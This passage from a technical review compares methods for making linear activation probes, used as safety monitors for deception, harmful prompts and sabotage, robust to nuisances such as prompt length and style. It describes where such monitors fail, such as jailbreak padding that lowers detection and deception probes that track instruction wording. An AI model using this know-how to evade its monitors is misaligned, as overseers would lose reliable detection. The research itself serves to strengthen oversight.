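| INLP | Nuisance | Weights of successive classifiers | Deletes them one after another |
| IsoAct | Nuisance | Fisher's directions for the nuisance | Moves points to a neutral value |

Of these methods, only IsoAct is built on Fisher's discriminant for the nuisance label. NAP's successes are good evidence for deletion in general, but we can learn little from them about whether Fisher's direction is the right one to delete.

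### The algorithm

The developer first decides how to label length. Two bins, long and short, give one direction, while five bins give up to four, which helps if the model encodes length along a curve. The developer can also treat length as continuous and regress the activations on the token count or its logarithm. The vector of regression slopes then replaces the mean difference δ, and the covariance of the residuals replaces Σ. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but finds only one direction.

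With bins, the next step is to compute two scatter matrices. Let there be N examples in C bins, with N_c examples and mean μ_c in bin c, and let μ be the overall mean. Then

S_W = 1/(N − C) · Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (x_i − μ_c)(x_i − μ_c)ᵀ

S_B = 1/(C − 1) · Σ_c N_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

S_W is the within-class covariance, with length bins as the classes, and S_B measures how far apart the bins' averages lie.

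Fisher's formula requires the inverse of S_W, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than coordinates. The usual fix is to add a small number ρ, called a ridge term, to every diagonal entry, which gives S_W + ρI. The larger ρ is, the closer Fisher's direction gets to the plain mean difference. In the earlier example with two coordinates, unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the two directions were 39 degrees apart. The angle shrinks to 22 degrees with ρ = 1 and to 5 degrees with ρ = 9.

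The directions are the solutions u of

S_B u = λ(S_W + ρI)u

with the largest λ, which is the ratio of between-bin to within-bin variance along u (counting the ridge as part of the latter). With two bins the solution is simply (S_W + ρI)⁻¹δ. There can be at most C − 1 useful directions, because the C bin averages, measured from the overall mean, span no more than C − 1 dimensions.

How many to delete is a matter of trial. A sensible rule is to add directions until a newly trained classifier can no longer predict length on held-out prompts, and to stop sooner if detection of the target suffers. Experience from speaker recognition suggests restraint. Karam and Campbell compared deletion with a softer alternative, in which the SVM's training loss includes the penalty

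(ξ/2)‖UUᵀw‖²

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the nuisance directions. At ξ = 0 this is an ordinary SVM, and as ξ goes to infinity it becomes NAP. In a system with only 300 numbers per recording, deleting 50 or 100 directions performed poorly because it removed such a large share of the space. In a system with about 19,000 numbers, a finite penalty on 256 directions, weighted by their variance, still beat the best version of NAP, which deleted 64.

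Deleting one length direction out of 4,000 removes a far smaller share of the space. How much useful information the probe loses still depends on how much of the target's signal lies along that direction, which can't be inferred from the number of dimensions.

The solutions u are generally not perpendicular to one another, so the developer builds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace. The developer then replaces each activation x with x − QQᵀx and trains the probe on the results. If the trained weights are w, the score is wᵀ(I − QQᵀ)x, so the developer can multiply the projection into the weights once, and the deployed probe needs no more computation than before. The developer should compute the directions from training data only, to avoid biasing the evaluation.

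### IsoAct

Park and colleagues follow this recipe up to the projection. They designed IsoAct for vectors that must satisfy a constraint, such as having length 1, which an ordinary projection would break. IsoAct moves each vector's coordinate along u towards that of a neutral reference point, then rescales the rest of the vector to restore the constraint. The reference point is an average of examples whose nuisance label a classifier can't predict with confidence. At full strength, every vector ends up with the same value along u, which for a single direction amounts to deletion followed by rescaling.

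They tested this on face images embedded by CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, with age, gender and race as the nuisances. They also retrieved images from text queries to check that the embeddings were still useful.

| Nuisance | Accuracy of a new linear probe, before | After IsoAct | Shuffled labels | Correct image ranked first, before | After IsoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
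| Age | 29.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Gender | 77.2% | 65.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Race | 39.7% | 20.3% | 14.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% |

Retrieval barely got worse, which supports the claim that deletion can do little harm to performance. But gender has two labels in this dataset, so Fisher's discriminant provides only one direction. After that direction was removed, a new linear probe still recovered gender 66 percent of the time. A rival method that removes a subspace without using Fisher's discriminant reduced this to 55 percent. A developer who labels prompts only as long or short would also get just one direction, and deleting it might leave plenty of length information behind.

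Fisher's formula may also have contributed little. CLIP embeddings have length 1 and 512 coordinates, so the average variance per coordinate is a few thousandths at most. Park and colleagues selected a ridge of 0.1 for age and race, which is much larger than that variance, so the resulting directions were probably close to the plain differences between group averages.

In the other main test, the vectors represented poses of small molecules bound to kinases, a family of enzymes, and the nuisance was the kinase's group. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting the group fell from 14.0 to 11.2 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for shuffled labels. AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.733 on one structural task and fell from 0.971 to 0.966 on another. The selected setting moved the vectors past the neutral value along the nuisance directions, whereas plain deletion would have stopped there.

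These tests show that removing Fisher directions can make a nuisance harder to read while leaving other information intact, but not that a probe trained afterwards is more trustworthy. None of them involved a language model or prompt length, and none trained a classifier on data where nuisance and target were deliberately correlated and then broke the correlation, which is the situation that worries developers of safety probes.

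### A test with prompt length

The closest test on prompt length is *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which used residualization. It tests whether a probe can predict, before Qwen3-4B writes anything, whether the model's code will pass a task's tests. The data are 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the model solved about 40 percent of them on its first attempt. The probe takes as input the 2,560-dimensional activation at the last token of the prompt, from one of the top eight layers.

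Prompt length is a plausible shortcut because longer problem statements may describe harder problems. The study regresses each of the 2,560 activation coordinates on the number of tokens in the prompt and keeps the residuals. It then reduces the residuals with PCA and trains a logistic regression on the result. It repeats this procedure for 50 random splits into training and test tasks, fitting the regressions only on the training tasks.

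| Input to the classifier | AUROC on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.881 |
| Activations after residualization | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The probe kept about 90 percent of its advantage over guessing, so it can't have relied almost entirely on length. Linear regression doesn't remove nonlinear traces of length, but three nonlinear models given only the token count scored no higher than 0.657. Even if the residualized activations still encoded the exact length of every prompt, length alone would not bring a classifier close to 0.842.

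This is reassuring about the original probe, but it is weaker evidence for deletion than it may seem, because residualization is a different operation. If b is the vector of regression slopes and n is the number of tokens, the residualized activation is x − bn minus a constant, and a probe with weights w scores it as wᵀx − (wᵀb)n plus a constant. The finished detector therefore takes the prompt's length as an extra input and corrects for it. A probe trained after deletion doesn't take the token count as an input, and its weights have to be perpendicular to the deleted direction, which residualization doesn't require.

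The study also did not find that removing length makes a probe more reliable on new data. All 50 splits came from the same 444 tasks, so a probe that used length benefited from it on the test tasks too, and a small loss is about the best result that removing length could achieve. Removing it could help only if the relationship between length and difficulty changed, for instance in a test set of long, easy problems and short, hard ones.

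Whether to remove length also depends on what the probe is meant to predict. If longer programming problems really are harder, length is legitimate evidence about whether the code will work, and a developer might want to keep it. The case for removing length is much stronger in a safety dataset where harmful prompts are longer only because of where they were collected, as may happen. Results on these coding tasks can't establish how much of a deception or harmfulness probe's accuracy would remain after removing length.

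## The case for reweighting by covariance instead of deleting

Supporters of reweighting would keep every direction and rely on Fisher's direction for the target, Σ⁻¹τ, to turn away from a nuisance that varies within each target class. The developer doesn't have to suspect that length is a problem. In speaker recognition, a form of this approach called WCCN worked about as well as deletion.

### How the covariance turns the probe

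Suppose that changing the target moves an activation by τ, and that raising the nuisance by one unit moves it by δ. For length, one unit could be a doubling of the token count. Suppose also that the nuisance is independent of the target, that it has variance a within each target class, and that everything else is noise with variance 1 in every direction. Then

Σ = I + aδδᵀ

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix of this kind:

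Σ⁻¹ = I − [a / (1 + a‖δ‖²)] δδᵀ

Multiplying by τ gives the probe's weights:

w = Σ⁻¹τ = τ − [a(δᵀτ) / (1 + a‖δ‖²)] δ

The probe is the mean difference minus a multiple of δ. If τ and δ are perpendicular, the multiple is zero, because the mean difference already ignores the nuisance. Otherwise the probe subtracts more of δ as a grows. One unit of the nuisance moves the score by δᵀw and a change of target moves it by τᵀw, so the nuisance sensitivity is

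δᵀw / τᵀw = δᵀτ / [‖τ‖² + a(‖τ‖²‖δ‖² − (δᵀτ)²)]

With τ = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1), this is 1/(1 + a). For the plain mean difference, it is 1 for every a. The table also gives AUROC, assuming Gaussian classes, for three probes: the mean difference, the Fisher direction, and the only probe possible after deleting δ.

| a | Fisher direction | Its nuisance sensitivity | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, Fisher | AUROC, δ deleted |
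|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 4 | (5, −4) | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Limit as a grows | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As a grows, w approaches τ − (δᵀτ/‖δ‖²)δ, which is what remains of τ after deleting δ. Deletion is therefore the limit of reweighting as the nuisance variance goes to infinity. At any finite variance, the Fisher direction has the higher AUROC because some of the target's signal lies along δ, and deletion discards it. But the Fisher probe still responds to the nuisance. A developer who expects much longer prompts in deployment than in training might reasonably prefer zero sensitivity to length over an extra hundredth of AUROC.

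The protection depends on the nuisance's variance relative to that of the other noise. If length is measured in doublings, a = 4 means a standard deviation of two doublings, so prompts with a median of 200 tokens would typically range from 50 to 800, which is plausible. But if the nuisance has only two values, each equally common, and δ is the whole shift between them, its variance is 1/4 and the sensitivity in the example is still 0.8. To reduce the sensitivity to 0.2, the variance of the other noise would have to be 1/16 instead of 1.

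Reweighting therefore does little to protect against a nuisance that barely varies in the training data. If all the training prompts have the same length, a is 0 and the probe is the plain mean difference, which may well respond to length in real prompts. The derivation also assumes that the nuisance has the same average in both classes. If harmful prompts are longer in training, the measured mean difference includes some of δ and the protection is weaker.

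### Evidence with balanced nuisances

Klein tested probes trained on restaurant reviews in which food and service sentiment were uncorrelated. The directions for the two sentiments still overlapped, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, so the mean-difference probe for service also responded to rewritten remarks about food. It did so by about as much as the overlap predicted (mean absolute error 0.11). Logistic regression, which can account for covariance, responded much less.

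In Klein's synthetic data, however, logistic regression had no such advantage. As the overlap between target and nuisance increased, the nuisance sensitivity of every standard type of probe rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03. Klein describes the signal-to-noise ratio in this setting as low. The formula gives the same result, since a nuisance that is small compared with the other noise hardly turns the Fisher direction.

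Safety data with matched prompts provide some indirect evidence. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so topic varied widely within each class but hardly differed between them. On embeddings from four models, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.843, compared with 0.668 to 0.738 for the mean difference. Logistic regression may have done better because it cancelled out topic, but Kadadekar did not measure how either score varies with topic.

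The advantage isn't universal. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the same two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the mean difference was better at sycophancy. They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

### Why a good probe may put weight on a nuisance

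At a = 4, the Fisher direction in the example is (5, −4). The second coordinate gets a nonzero weight even though its average is the same in both classes. The first coordinate contains the target and the nuisance, and the second contains only the nuisance, so subtracting the second from the first cancels much of the nuisance.

Statisticians call the second coordinate a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction despite having no association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusually high, even though age alone does not predict the disease.

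Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start with the simplest case, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z is the target and η is a disturbance. A classifier that uses only x₁ makes errors, one that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess, and the weights (1, −1) recover z exactly. They then replace η with Gaussian noise in the two coordinates, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The optimal weight on x₂ becomes −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, this gives the direction (1, −0.8) from the first example of Fisher's method above.

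Wilming and colleagues distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, which influences both the target and another feature and so creates a spurious association between them. Prompt length can play either role. If both classes have the same mix of long and short prompts, length is a suppressor, and measuring and subtracting it improves the probe. If the harmful prompts are longer because of where they were collected, length predicts the label, and the probe may add it instead.

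To tell which has happened, a developer can compute δᵀw, which is how much the whole score changes when the nuisance changes. Checking whether the probe puts weight on a length coordinate isn't enough. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both inputs matter equally, although the second only removes the disturbance.

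Whitening doesn't reliably make the weights easier to interpret. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five transforms to Wilming and colleagues' two-coordinate model. After four of them, the optimal classifier still had weight on the second coordinate. The exception was regressing each coordinate on the other, and Clark and colleagues expect that to fail too with more coordinates.

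### Whitening before logistic regression

Logistic regression can learn to cancel a nuisance, but the usual way of training it makes this harder. Bajwa and Poesio followed an existing recipe for deception probes, scaling every coordinate to unit variance and fitting a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w. The penalty limits overfitting, but it also favors high-variance directions, because a smaller weight along them has the same effect on the probe's output.

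To see why, rotate the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and let σⱼ² be the variance of coordinate j. A change of one standard deviation in that coordinate moves the score by vⱼ = σⱼwⱼ. Written in terms of these movements, a penalty of strength κ is

κ Σⱼ wⱼ² = κ Σⱼ vⱼ² / σⱼ²

A coordinate with variance 100 incurs a hundredth of the penalty of one with variance 1 for the same influence on the score. If length varies a lot in the activations and harmfulness varies little, a penalized probe will lean towards length whenever length helps to fit the labels. Whitening removes this preference by giving every direction a variance of 1. Scaling the original coordinates one by one doesn't, because they remain correlated and some combinations of them still vary far more than others.

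Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* and show that the preference persists without a penalty. If a linear rule can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the shortest w that keeps every example on the correct side of the threshold by at least a fixed margin in score. Safety probes can often classify every training example correctly because activations have thousands of coordinates and the training sets may contain only a few hundred examples.

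Their proof also connects whitening to Fisher's method. In their synthetic setting, with balanced classes and more coordinates than examples, the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data has weights proportional to the inverse covariance times the mean difference. This is Fisher's formula, using the covariance of all the examples together and a generalized inverse, since the ordinary inverse doesn't exist.

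Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the target is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the nuisance is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The researchers measured the probe's accuracy on the worst-classified of the four combinations of bird and background. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each coordinate separately. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the target is hair colour and the nuisance is gender. The researchers used no nuisance labels to fit the probes or choose the penalty strength.

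The result on text was much less encouraging. In MultiNLI, the target is whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the nuisance is a negation word in the second sentence. Whitening shifted the classifier towards lower-variance directions, as intended, but made no significant difference to its performance on the worst group. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it to judge entailment.

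They acknowledge that whitening assumes spurious features have high variance. A nuisance can easily have low variance. Suppose 2 percent of the harmful prompts in a training set end with a particular template and no harmless ones do. The template adds little to the overall variance, so an ordinary penalized probe may largely ignore it. Whitening scales that direction up to the same variance as every other, which may make the probe start relying on the template. Whitening also doesn't remove a correlation between nuisance and target. In the synthetic data, it makes the probe insensitive to the scale of the spurious feature, but the feature keeps some weight as long as it predicts the label.

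Whitening takes little enough compute to be worth trying on any safety probe, but the gains were on image classifiers, and the one language task showed no benefit. The common recipe of scaling each coordinate separately is also worth testing before use, since on Waterbirds it did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. It wasn't harmful with a newer network on CelebA, though, where it performed about as well as whitening.

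### Fisher directions in detectors of harmful prompts

Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector has a separate Fisher direction for each layer of the language model. It projects the last token's activation at each layer onto that layer's direction, computes seven features of the resulting sequence, such as how steadily it rises, and feeds them to a small neural network. They also ran the detector with other directions and with different covariance estimates, which shows how much the covariance contributes. They scored each version by its average F1 on eight benchmarks.

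| Direction used at each layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Fisher, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Fisher, full covariance, no regularization | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Fisher, full covariance, regularized | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The network does surprisingly well with random directions. Replacing them with mean differences adds 8 or 9 points, and also using the covariance adds less than 1 more. Regularization keeps the inverse covariance from magnifying sampling noise in low-variance directions. Without it, the Fisher direction is about 16 points worse than a random one. The possible loss from a poor covariance estimate is therefore much larger than the gain from a good one.

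The third row shows that dividing by each coordinate's variance while ignoring the correlations did slightly worse than ignoring the covariance altogether. The gain therefore came from the correlations, as we would expect if the probe is cancelling shared variation, because that requires information about how the coordinates vary together.

Mohammad and Bayazıt didn't measure whether the Fisher direction reduces sensitivity to length. In their closest test, they appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. Adding 200 tokens lowered F1 on Llama from 86.3 to 81.5, so the detector still responds to padding. But the padding changed the content near the last token as well as the length, and there is no matching figure for the mean difference.

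*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a second detector that uses covariance in a similar way. At each layer, it classifies a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the covariance, from the average harmful and the average safe activation. It assumes the same covariance for both classes, so with equal priors each layer has the same boundary as a Fisher probe. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average F1 ranged from 86.0 to 90.2, compared with 88.9 for the best dedicated moderation model. This is good evidence that covariance-based probes are practical monitors, but it doesn't establish how they respond to length.

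### Steering and ablation

Several experiments on covariance alter the model's behaviour instead of detecting it, so their results don't carry over directly to probes. In the example with a = 4, the best direction for detecting the target is (5, −4), but a change in the target moves the activation along (1, 0). To induce the property, one would add (1, 0), because adding (5, −4) would also change the coordinate that contains only the nuisance.

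An independent researcher compared plain and whitened mean differences for refusal and sycophancy. The test was to delete each direction while the model wrote its answer and check whether the behaviour became rarer. On Gemma 2, deleting the plain mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while deleting the whitened version lowered it by 17. On Llama 3, whitening made no difference for sycophancy and gave somewhat worse results for refusal. These experiments provide little evidence about detection. The researcher's version of whitening is also closer to NAP than to reweighting, because it deletes the direction of greatest within-class variance before computing the mean difference.

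The researcher attributes the failures of the plain mean difference to unequal class covariances. But equal covariance wouldn't be enough to make the mean difference optimal. As shown earlier, even for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the best direction is Σ⁻¹τ.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison between covariance and deletion in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. When they skewed the data so that about 90 percent of the examples came from one cluster of topics, the score for a plain difference of averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Deleting the topic direction gave 0.583 but required topic labels. Their own method scored 0.543 without topic labels. It keeps only the directions in which activations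 vary more for the chosen concept than for the others.

Deletion worked slightly better when the researchers knew what to delete, and using the covariance gave most of the benefit when they didn't. But their covariance method also deletes directions, choosing them by covariance instead of nuisance labels. The result therefore supports the claim that covariance can reveal an unlabeled nuisance, but it doesn't show whether shrinking that nuisance is better than removing it.

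## The case for correcting the training data

Deletion and covariance reweighting both take the training examples as given. Another view is that the sample is at fault, because a probe learns to treat length as evidence of harm when the harmful prompts in its training data tend to be longer. Deletion needs a nuisance label for every example, and a developer can use the same labels to balance the data instead. With two values each for target and nuisance, the examples fall into four cells, such as long harmful prompts and short harmless ones. If long prompts make up the same share of the harmful and harmless classes, length no longer predicts the label, so treating it as a sign of harm doesn't help the probe fit the training data.

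### Weighting the four cells

In the earlier dataset of 2,000 prompts, 90 percent of the harmful prompts are long and 90 percent of the harmless ones are short. To balance it, the developer gives each of the four combinations of harmfulness and length a quarter of the total weight and multiplies each prompt's training loss by its weight.

| Cell | Prompts | Weight per prompt | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
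| Harmful, long | 900 | 0.556 | 500 |
| Harmful, short | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless, long | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless, short | 900 | 0.556 | 500 |

This makes the estimates noisier, because 200 rare prompts now carry half the weight. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 2000² / (1800 × 0.556² + 200 × 5²) ≈ 720

The weighted class averages are about as noisy as averages over 720 equally weighted prompts. Subsampling every cell to 100 prompts would leave 400, so weighting wastes less data. With either method, the effective sample size shrinks as the correlation rises. With cells of 990, 10, 10 and 990 prompts, it is 79 for weighting and 40 for subsampling.

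Before weighting, the measured mean difference is τ + 0.8δ, because the share of long prompts is 80 percentage points higher among the harmful ones. After weighting, it is τ, provided length shifts the activations equally in both classes. But the probe can still respond to length if τ and δ overlap. In the earlier example, where τ = (1, 0), δ = (1, 1) and the noise has variance 1, balancing lowers the Fisher probe's nuisance sensitivity from 1.38 to 0.80, while deleting δ would lower it to 0. The sensitivity left after balancing is often smaller in real data, and Klein found that uncorrelated training data removed most of the systematic effect.

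With only two length bins, the long harmful prompts could still be longer than the long harmless ones, so length matching uses narrower bins. Devbunova sorted benchmark questions into 30 bins by character count and drew an equal number of user requests for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per class. But matching can select unusual prompts. User requests were typically less than half as long as benchmark questions, so the matched requests were much longer than usual, and long requests may contain more pasted text or cover different topics. A developer who matches lengths should also check for false alarms on unmatched prompts.

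### When weights have no effect

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out that cell weights don't change the final logistic regression if a linear rule can classify every training example correctly and there is no penalty on the size of w. This weakness is particularly relevant to probes because activations often meet the first condition.

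To see why, consider an example whose score is on the correct side of the threshold by a large margin s. Its logistic loss is about e^(−s). A short harmful prompt has nine times the weight of a long one, and

9e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln 9))

so the extra weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. Without a penalty, training keeps making w longer and the margins keep growing, until a shift of 2.2 is negligible. The probe converges to the maximum-margin classifier with or without the weights, as simulations in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also show.

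Subsampling changes the classifier because it can remove the examples closest to the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this can give a lower worst-group error than training on all the data when the distributions have tails, as Gaussians do. The largest of 900 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. The outliers of a large cell can therefore push the boundary into the region occupied by a small one. With uniform distributions, which have no tails, subsampling makes no difference.

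Idrissi and colleagues tested weighting and subsampling on four benchmarks, training whole networks instead of probes. Average accuracy on the worst cell was 73.5 percent without balancing, 78.4 percent with weighting and 78.8 percent with subsampling. With only weak regularization, that accuracy fell by 12 points for weighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. A developer who weights the cells should therefore also penalize large coefficients in the probe.

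### Refitting the last layer

This approach builds on Deep Feature Reweighting, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network on unbalanced data, then replaced its last layer with a logistic regression fitted on a small, balanced set of held-out examples. This is essentially a linear probe on frozen activations. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights, which makes use of some of the data that a single subset would leave out.

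| Benchmark | Worst cell, before | Worst cell, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In CivilComments, the target is whether an online comment is toxic, and the nuisance is whether it mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Average accuracy fell on every benchmark because the nuisance helps predict the target on most examples.

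These large gains came from changing only the last layer, so the networks must already have learned the target. Another experiment supports this. A network trained only on birds in their usual surroundings scored 38.4 percent on the worst cell of the ordinary test images, but 94 percent when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey.

This is encouraging for safety probes, but these networks were trained on the target itself. A language model may have had no such training for deception, so its activations may represent deception less clearly, and balancing the data can't add a signal that the activations lack.

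### Paired prompts

Unlike balancing cells, pairing doesn't require a label for each nuisance, so it can handle nuisances that nobody has named. The developer builds pairs of examples that differ only in the target. The difference between the two activations, averaged over pairs, contains τ but nothing that the members of each pair share, such as topic. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used test sets that pair each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that relies on the prompt's topic can do no better than chance.

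Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They inserted the same factual statement as Gemma 2 9B's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so the reply's topic, wording and length were identical under both instructions. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the activations apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true.

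The standard pair of instructions gave a mean AUROC of only 0.689 on ten deception datasets. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of facts 2.5 percent. The researchers then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

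| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the best probes were chosen using the test results. But the choice isn't just luck, since the best of 16 targeted probes on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This suggests that the training data are the bottleneck, although those probes could have used shortcuts specific to each dataset.

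Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but their results are also consistent with the probes learning the wording of the instructions. The standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Apollo Research found that a deception probe fired far less on responses unrelated to deception, and suggested that the probe may partly detect text about deception.

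*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives direct evidence that a probe's direction depends on the wording of its prompts. Noël placed identical task text inside six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then computed the mean difference for all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37. Taking the difference within a pair removes what the two prompts share, but the effect of the words that create the contrast stays in the probe. The obvious remedy is to use many wordings for both classes.

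### Rewriting prompts in other styles and lengths

A developer can also rewrite existing prompts so that the nuisance varies while the label stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests this with Gemma 3 models, which answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. Probes trained on neutral text reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on other neutral text. The tests then added eight styles, including pirate, slang and formal academic.

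| Training text | Test text | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The rows average over different styles, so the exact gain is uncertain, but on the larger model the probe went from chance-level to near-perfect detection. Style didn't vary in the neutral data, so it couldn't predict the label, and covariance reweighting offers no protection in that case. The four added styles supplied the missing variation, and the benefit carried over to styles that weren't in the training data.

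It is much less clear that the improved probes detect lying. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29 to 41 percent of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, since the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to deceive. A probe that still separates the classes almost perfectly is probably detecting the instruction. Varying the style of the training data made the probe robust to style but did not stop it from relying on the instruction.

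Adding long prompts to the training data can work just as well for correcting length. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average over tokens, on short prompts only, and it missed 87.88 percent of the cyberattack requests in very long prompts. Including long prompts in training lowered this to 1.34 percent and raised false alarms on long prompts from 0.0 to 1.17 percent. But training took 22 times the resources, and their rolling-window probe did almost as well without any long training prompts, so changing the pooling rule is a less resource-intensive way to fix failures caused by pooling.

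Rewriting can introduce nuisances of its own. When a language model turned Devbunova's user requests into benchmark questions, it filled in the answers to some of them. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards. Changing only one property is also difficult. Two judge models accepted 93 percent of Klein's gender swaps, but only 58 percent of the rewrites that added or removed a negation. The accepted rewrites may not be representative of all the prompts.

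### Unnamed nuisances, rare positives and empty cells

Balancing the data for length does not balance it for format, and each additional two-valued nuisance doubles the number of cells. Five such nuisances and a two-valued target make 64 cells, so 2,000 prompts would average about 31 per cell, and many cells would be empty if the nuisances were correlated. Whitening has an advantage here because it needs no nuisance labels.

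Realistic data don't solve the problem either. Researchers at Anthropic collected lies that models had told in 12 settings and trained the same models to detect them. AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie that were in the training data, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds that weren't. These detectors were fine-tuned models, but a probe could easily have the same difficulty.

How varied the training data needs to be depends on what the probe detects. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.98 for detecting high-stakes situations but 0.80 for detecting whether a reply follows instructions. Within one kind, 7 to 11 examples typically gave half of the achievable improvement. For instruction following, a few examples of many kinds are therefore better than many examples of a few kinds.

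Rare positives are a more serious obstacle. If 19 of the 20 sabotage examples in the earlier case are long, equal cell weights would give the one short example half of the class's weight and reduce the effective sample size from 20 to 3.8. A better option is to keep the sabotage examples equally weighted and select ordinary prompts of which 95 percent are also long. Length then no longer predicts the label, and the developer can still use thousands of the millions of ordinary prompts available. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten positives, keeping many negatives raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 on average over training with equal numbers of both classes.

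They also tried writing more positives with a language model. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but performance got worse with 10 or 20 times as many, apparently because the probes learned the generator's style. Only the positives were synthetic, so that style predicted the label. Rewriting the negatives with the same generator should reduce the problem.

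If all 20 sabotage examples are long, the cell for short sabotage is empty, and reweighting cannot fill it. The developer can still compare the sabotage examples with long ordinary prompts. But if all the ordinary prompts are short, length and sabotage have identical labels. Deletion based on those data then fails too, because Fisher's direction for length is the same as Fisher's direction for sabotage.

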